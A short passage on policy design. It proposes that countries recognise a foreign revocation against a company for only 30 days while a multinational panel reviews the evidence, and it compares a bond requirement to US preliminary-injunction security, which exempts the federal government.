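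Other countries could limit the damage by recognising a foreign revocation for only 30 days, while a panel from several countries examined the evidence. A fraudster would still lose its customers immediately, but an honest company with $1 million in annual revenue would lose about $82,000 if the panel cleared it.

The government that made the accusation could have to repay that loss. American courts generally require a company that wants a preliminary injunction to put up security first, to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A country that asked everyone else to honour its revocation could likewise have to post a bond. But the American rule exempts the federal government, and other governments would probably want the same exemption.
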